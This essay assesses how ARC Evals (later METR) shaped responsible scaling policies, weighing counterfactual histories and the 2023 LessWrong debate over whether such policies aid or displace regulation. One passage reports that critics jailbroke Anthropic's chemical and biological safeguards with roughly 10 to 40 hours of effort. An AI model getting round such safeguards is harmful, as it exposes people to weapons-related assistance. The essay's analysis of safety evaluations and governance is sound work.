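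thezvi makes the most serious charge, that Anthropic broke promises other people had relied on. He argues that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust Anthropic or one another, though he credits the company with announcing the change in advance. Still, someone who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of the promise to pause cannot undo that decision. By Amodei's own account, this kind of trust had helped Anthropic recruit, which makes the small print a weaker excuse.

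Anthropic's supporters can reply that it later delayed models without being obliged to. Besides postponing its next round of training, it pushed back the full internal use of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. These are signs of good faith, but a commitment is meant for occasions when a company would rather not keep it, and a voluntary delay is little evidence of what Anthropic would do then. Amodei's assurance also depends on what the company believes, and it includes no test or threshold that could show that belief to be wrong.

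METR worked within the new system and wrote critical reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, though this does not mean it approved of dropping the commitment to pause. Anthropic's first policy had given outsiders no comparable role, so METR gained influence over how the company assesses risk even as the company abandoned the most demanding part of METR's proposal. METR had written in October 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

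### What remains of the five components

Anthropic still has limits, in the sense that it describes which abilities would be dangerous. It has kept firm protections against known chemical and biological weapons and promises to maintain or improve these ASL-3 safeguards. For more advanced dangers, it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, because it found lists of specific controls too rigid. It still evaluates its models, but chooses the tests as it goes.

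Anthropic's policy has stronger accountability measures than it did in 2023. Besides the Risk Reports and outside reviewers, the company has promised that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed its procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. The company also publishes a record of its changes to the policy, which meets ARC Evals' request that companies not change their policies in secret, but the changes are hard to follow because there were four revisions in under five months.

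The companies have cut back the response component the most, and it constrains them more than any other component. Saying that four of the five components survive would therefore exaggerate how much of the proposal is left.

Some of the surviving provisions are also poor evidence of ARC Evals' lasting influence, because California now requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds. Anthropic would have had to keep something similar even if it had lost interest in the idea. The outside reviews and the trust's veto are better evidence that Anthropic still takes accountability seriously, since they go beyond what the law requires. But Anthropic says the Roadmap's non-binding public goals come from the successes of its own policy and from the transparency laws it had supported, so the nonprofit does not deserve credit for all of the new structure.

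ARC Evals had described the policies as something companies could experiment with and change quickly, and hoped their experience would lead to better regulation, so revision alone does not count against the nonprofit. Its proposal also provided for continuing despite the risk, so a company could give up a pause without abandoning everything in the proposal. But Anthropic's decision does count against the stronger claim that ARC Evals had persuaded the company to bind itself. Anthropic kept the promise while that required a reasonable sacrifice, and withdrew it when it expected the sacrifice to become much greater.

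ARC Evals may nevertheless have influenced the way Anthropic loosened its policy. Competition can explain why Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wanted an exception, but not why it promised to admit that its own models were dangerous, report on its advocacy and ask its board and trust for approval. ARC Evals had asked for a similar admission, for advocacy and for openness with the board in 2023, and Karnofsky worked on both documents.

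## What would probably have happened without ARC Evals

Without ARC Evals, Anthropic would probably still have published a policy with capability thresholds, perhaps a few months later and with a less sensitive test for autonomous replication. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published something too, and most other companies would still have waited for a government deadline. It is less certain that governments would have asked for thresholds and a promise to stop.

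This judgement depends on who is left out of the alternative history. Christiano knew Amodei years before ARC existed, so they might have discussed conditional promises even if Barnes had never started her project. The alternative histories below keep Christiano and remove only Barnes's team, with its tests, advice and September 2023 proposal. Removing Christiano as well would probably make a bigger difference, since Anthropic and the nonprofit both give him much of the credit for the design.

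### Four alternative histories

| Alternative history | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic writes a similar policy alone | It announced its plan in March 2023 | ARC Evals gave it substantial advice |
| Governments ask for such policies anyway | They were already seeking safety commitments in 2023 | The White House asked for no thresholds, and ARC contributed to the British guidance |
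| A different design prevails | Other dangerous industries already used one | AI companies had not adopted it |
| Nothing comparable appears for years | Most companies waited until the 2025 deadline | Anthropic had already announced its plan |

The evidence best supports the scenario in which Anthropic acts alone. The company had said it would soon make a public commitment of this kind, and Amodei's reasons for wanting one did not depend on ARC Evals. Without the nonprofit, Anthropic would mainly have lacked help with testing.

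Some evidence of that help comes from the discussion of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which Christiano published in October 2023. A commenter from ARC Evals, apparently Barnes, wrote that the group had helped draft Anthropic's method for drawing out a model's abilities. She thought the details were important, including the low pass mark of one success in ten attempts and first training the model on similar tasks.

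A company working alone might have chosen a weaker testing method. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task 10% of the time. Testers who try ten times have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A company that tried only once would have had a 10% chance, and could easily have concluded that the model was harmless.

In the same discussion, someone, apparently Christiano, wrote that ARC "may have had a role" in making autonomous replication so prominent. He liked it as a test because it was probably easier for a model than almost anything catastrophic, so it would give a warning. But he worried that most people would find it improbable and "a bit science-fiction-y" compared with dangers such as cyberattacks. Without ARC Evals, companies would probably have paid less attention to autonomous replication.

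Governments would have asked for safety commitments anyway, since the White House obtained some in July 2023. That month, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed ways to regulate the most capable models. Its 24 authors included Leung and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which later contributed to the British guidance. So even without ARC Evals, British officials could have consulted people who had thought hard about AI regulation.

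It is harder to say what those officials would have requested. The White House commitments covered tests and basic security, and the joint paper of May 2023 recommended pauses but did not match safeguards to levels of ability. Britain might have combined these ideas and asked companies to test their models and plan what to do if the results were bad. It seems less likely that Britain would have asked for specific safeguards at each threshold without ARC Evals' proposal, though Anthropic's policy could have supplied the idea if it had been published in time.

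A different design was also available. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos (2023) argued that AI companies should start from the methods of other dangerous industries. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then looks for everything that might go wrong, estimates how likely and severe each problem would be, and makes changes until the risks are acceptable.

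For biological weapons, for example, ARC Evals wanted to know whether a model could guide a non-expert through making one. Campos wanted the company to first set a limit on the harm itself, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, and then show that its model was within it. He gave nuclear power as a precedent, since American regulators require a reactor design to have an expected rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years.

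Such a limit would make it easier to tell whether a company was breaking its promise, if someone could estimate the risk. Campos thought experts and forecasters could do this, as nuclear engineers had learned to do with little data about accidents. But he wrote that no AI company had implemented the existing risk frameworks, and the absence of ARC Evals would not have given them a new reason to start. In December 2025 SaferAI scored companies against criteria of this kind, and none got more than 35%.

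Christiano's experience supports the bleakest of the four histories. He wrote that in most cases where he had seen people discuss voluntary policies, or had advocated them himself, the most likely alternative was "less rather than more action". He had a reason to see the alternatives that way because he was promoting the policies, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft behaved much as he would have predicted. They knew of Anthropic's policy in 2023 and had a direct request from the British government, yet they published nothing comparable until the 2025 deadline was close.

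Without ARC Evals, the outcome could have varied by company. Anthropic might have acted alone, while Amazon might have done nothing until a government insisted. ARC Evals therefore probably had little effect on the timing of Amazon's policy, unless it prompted the government's request.

### What thanks and a borrowed test can show

Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, and Anthropic's test for autonomous replication closely resembles ARC Evals' own. These two facts should change a judgement of ARC Evals' influence by very different amounts. The numbers below are invented.

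Suppose a company would thank the nonprofit 90% of the time if it could not have produced its policy without the nonprofit, and 60% of the time if it could have. The second figure is high because people also thank helpers they did not need. If 100 out of 200 companies needed the nonprofit, 90 of those would thank it, and so would 60 of the other 100. Of the 150 companies that thanked it, 90 would have needed it, so an acknowledgment raises the probability that a company needed the nonprofit only from 50% to 60%.

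The same few people were behind the acknowledgments in Anthropic's policy, its announcement and Amodei's speech, so together these are only slightly stronger evidence than one acknowledgment. A second, independent acknowledgment with the same likelihoods would raise the figure to 69%.

The invented chances used earlier for a threshold on autonomous replication can also be applied to the unusual test. A company that borrowed from ARC Evals would have an 80% chance of having the test, and one that worked alone would have a 10% chance. Among 100 companies of each kind, 80 borrowers and 10 independent companies would have it. If borrowing and working alone were equally likely to begin with, finding the test would therefore raise the probability of borrowing from 50% to about 89%.

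The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who first gave each claim a 20% chance should raise their estimate for borrowing to 67% after finding the test, but their estimate that the nonprofit was necessary to only 27% after reading the acknowledgment.

The 89% is about where a test came from, and the 60% is about whether Anthropic would have had a policy at all without ARC Evals. The 89% is not the chance that Anthropic needed ARC Evals, because a company can borrow a test for a policy it would have written anyway.

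### How much time ARC Evals may have gained

Most of these histories end with some kind of policy, so it is useful to ask how much later it would have appeared. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without ARC Evals there was a 30% chance of no delay to Anthropic's policy, a 40% chance of a six-month delay, a 20% chance of 18 months and a 10% chance of 36 months. The average delay is 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 18 + 0.1 × 36, or 9.6 months.

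The average depends heavily on the long delays. In this example, the 36-month delay has only a 10% chance but contributes 3.6 of the 9.6 months. The table shows how much the result changes with other probabilities.

| View of ARC Evals' influence | No delay | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 60% | 30% | 8% | 2% | 4.0 months |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 9.6 months |
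| Generous | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 18.0 months |

For Anthropic, the sceptical row seems closest to the truth. The company had already announced its plan, so a three-year delay is hard to believe. The generous row would be more reasonable if Christiano and ARC persuaded Anthropic to make that announcement.

An average also gives every month equal weight, although some mattered more than others. Anthropic adopted its policy about 20 months before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it used ASL-3 safeguards. A six-month delay would have left it about 14 months to prepare, which might have been enough. An 18-month delay would have left about two months, and a 36-month delay would have pushed the policy to more than a year after the model's release.

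Karnofsky gives the most specific account of what Anthropic gained from having a policy by then. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his 2026 defence of the rewrite, he says that without something very like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) in the areas of greatest concern. Researchers prioritised classifiers that block dangerous requests largely because the policy pressured them to. Other staff then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, handle customer complaints and decide who deserved an exemption.

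This is plausible because the work involved many departments, and people with other priorities might easily have neglected it. Karnofsky saw this firsthand, though he also had a reason to think well of a policy he had helped promote. He is "pretty uncertain" whether the result justified the effort.

People also disagree about how strong the protection became. A critic who replied to Karnofsky estimated that anyone could jailbreak the models with roughly ten hours of effort. Another participant pointed out that the critic's example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's safeguards did not cover at the time. One of the people behind that example then said that they had later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and that the vulnerability had since been patched.

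### Published estimates

Christiano wrote in 2023 that a very good responsible scaling policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk from AI tenfold. He thought signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. His estimate is the best-known number in this debate, but it is about how much good such policies could do, not how much of the credit belongs to ARC Evals.

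One reader called this claim "wild", arguing that a pause of a few years might not help much if making advanced AI safe turned out to be extremely hard. Christiano replied in the comments on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he was assuming international coordination to regulate AI, and that very good policies would require a much longer pause if the problem was that hard. The reader raised his own estimate of the risk reduction from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. A 20% risk of catastrophe would fall to 2% with Christiano's factor and to 16% with the reader's revised one.

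Neither figure applies to the policies companies adopted, which are much weaker than the ones Christiano had in mind. To estimate ARC Evals' impact from either figure, one would have to reduce the figure to reflect the actual policies and then multiply it by the nonprofit's share of responsibility for them.

METR's *Sitemap* for 2024 lists a post announcing new support through The Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. This shows that funders valued METR's work, but it doesn't show how companies would have behaved without METR, since a funder might support the nonprofit for its tests alone.

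### The dispute of October 2023

ARC Evals could also have made things worse. In the weeks before the British summit, supporters and critics argued about whether responsible scaling policies would lead to regulation or replace it. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Many of the main posts appeared between 14 and 29 October, according to the site's index of the discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policies*.

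Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the most optimistic case. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and could write that condition into a responsible scaling policy. Companies and governments would then have something definite to adopt. He thought companies would accept limits on future models more readily than limits on present ones. He also considered governments very good at forcing a reckless minority to comply once most companies had agreed.

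Hubinger described how this might go well. Governments would base "hard regulation" on the companies' policies. By the time a model might be able to take over, researchers would know how to examine its inner workings and show whether it was safe. A company that could not show that its model was safe would have to stop making its models more powerful until it could.

Christiano and Karnofsky both thought an immediate pause would be better in an ideal world. Christiano doubted that governments would agree to a pause that was global, lasting and extended to computer chips, and a pause on large training runs only in the West might drive development to countries with laxer rules. He believed company policies would make regulation easier, because governments could learn from existing practice and build on it. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" about the policies if he had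 thought they would make regulation harder.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) hoped for a broad coalition. People who considered the dangers remote would reject an immediate pause, but they might still agree that certain test results would justify one.

Karnofsky took seriously the worry that governments would treat company policies as sufficient, but by his reasoning the policies would help either way. With strong political support for tougher rules, he expected governments to treat the industry's standards as a minimum. Without that support, he thought having conditional pauses in those standards would be a major benefit.

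Critics replied that the policies could themselves affect political support. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that groups like Anthropic and ARC would make a moratorium less realistic by calling it unrealistic. Geoffrey Miller told Karnofsky that surveys already suggested considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this support would extend to a pause on making chips, which could destroy many jobs and effectively dismantle a powerful industry.

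Campos thought the name was misleading, since "responsible scaling" implies that a company will continue to scale. He expected companies to push for weak versions of the policies and policymakers to accept them, because they seemed to offer safety without sacrificing progress. He also objected to the competitor clause, which he called the "white knight clause". He argued that every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals, so every company could use the clause to justify going ahead.

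Campos recommended changing the name and stating plainly that the policies were not a model for regulation. He also wanted each policy to point readers to a description of the rules that would be sufficient.

ARC Evals edited its proposal on 26 October, the day after Campos published his criticism. METR explains in a footnote that some readers had worried that the group would seem to consider the policies a good substitute for regulation. Others had feared that it would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate one, even if the world could achieve the latter "globally and reliably". In the edited text, the group rejects the policies as a substitute for regulation, and it adds in the footnote that its members' views on pauses varied.

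The edit clarified ARC Evals' position on regulation but did not address Campos's other complaints. The group kept the name and the competitor clause, and set no numerical limit on risk. It referred readers to Christiano and Barnes for views on stronger measures. Barnes apparently favored more caution than the proposal required, since the commenter from ARC Evals wrote that if she ran the world, she would not be scaling up current systems.

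### How the predictions turned out

Hubinger was right that governments would build on the companies' policies. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that involve safety frameworks, but none has imposed the general duty to pause that his plan needed. In a 2026 reply below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter, evidently Hubinger, wrote that his case had always depended on the policies becoming regulation, which was "now extremely unlikely to happen". He presumably meant regulation strong enough to stop a dangerous model.

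Christiano had claimed only that the policies would make effective regulation more likely, which is harder to check. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a substantial part of the most promising regulation is a requirement to have something like a responsible scaling policy. He had found that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they can much more easily require what companies already do.

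If Karnofsky is right, the policies helped these laws pass but also limited what they could demand. Companies had shown they could write and publish frameworks, but none had shown it could stop for a long time because a test crossed a threshold, so legislators had no example of that to copy.

Karnofsky's own prediction from 2023 has fared worse. He had expected conditional pauses in industry standards to be especially valuable if political support for strict regulation was weak. Support did turn out to be weak, but Anthropic then withdrew its general promise to pause, and Karnofsky supported the withdrawal. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal for him. His 2023 essay is consistent with this, because it presents agreement on conditional pauses mainly as a route to regulation.

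Campos's concerns have held up better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reserved some freedom to respond to less careful rivals, as he feared. The new American laws largely let companies choose their own thresholds. He had also asked for evidence that companies would become more ambitious within a few years, but the leading companies have become less ambitious about pauses. He was less right about accountability, since Anthropic now accepts more outside scrutiny than it did in 2023.

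However, weak laws are not evidence that company policies displaced strong ones, because legislators may have been unwilling to pass strict laws for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind other countries. To show that the policies displaced stronger laws, a critic would need to find officials who were prepared to support stricter rules but changed their minds because companies already had policies.

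Company policies did not stop people from proposing stricter rules. California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for certain harms, and New York's legislature at first voted for a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models. A critic of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, apparently Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, claimed that direct regulation had more support than conditional promises. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no appetite for limiting the size of training runs or slowing AI immediately. The critic then cited SB 1047 and calls to halt data centre construction as examples of the support he meant.

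Even a small fall in the chance of a strict law could outweigh the time that ARC Evals gained. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a law would do as much good as having company policies ten years earlier. If the nonprofit's proposal reduced the chance of the law by eight percentage points, the expected loss would be 0.08 × 120 months, or 9.6 months, which would cancel the whole gain in the middle row of the table. If it reduced the chance by one point, the expected loss would be only 1.2 months.

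But if Anthropic would have published a similar policy without ARC Evals, most of this harm would have happened anyway. Critics who blame the nonprofit for displacing regulation have to believe, as its admirers do, that it made a large difference.

### Costs inside companies and among researchers

The policies also had side effects inside Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. Declaring this could have obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

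Karnofsky felt this incentive himself, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards would be ready in time. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. ARC Evals' proposal carried the same risk, because it too made the most serious consequences depend on a company's own test results.

Karnofsky also thinks Anthropic may have put too much effort into protecting its model weights. The policy led the company to work hard on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a very large file harder to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that less glamorous security work suffered. He accepts some of the blame because he emphasised the theft of weights in the past, as ARC Evals did in its proposal.

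Some people may have relied on promises that Anthropic could not keep. The critic, apparently Habryka, says employees repeatedly told him the company would protect its most dangerous models from hackers working for a state, or pause if it could not. He thought the company could not achieve this level of security without drastic measures. In his experience, others took the promise as a sign that such security was feasible, and supported racing against China assuming China could not steal the results.

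The same critic believes the policies did the most harm by drawing people away from other work. He estimates that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety went to plans based on evaluations and conditional commitments, and thinks some of it could have gone to persuading governments to slow AI directly. Karnofsky disputed this, arguing that interest in evaluations began before the policies and that most people in AI safety work on neither.

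A METR representative, apparently Barnes, replied that only two or three of its current staff had been working full-time on technical AI safety when they joined. Another participant named 14 people at METR who had been in the field for years and would probably have worked on related projects otherwise. The representative answered that many of them had been students, grantmakers or part-time contractors. Her count is a fair response to the charge that METR took technical researchers away from other safety work, but it does not cover people who might have gone into policy or advocacy, which the critic considered more valuable.
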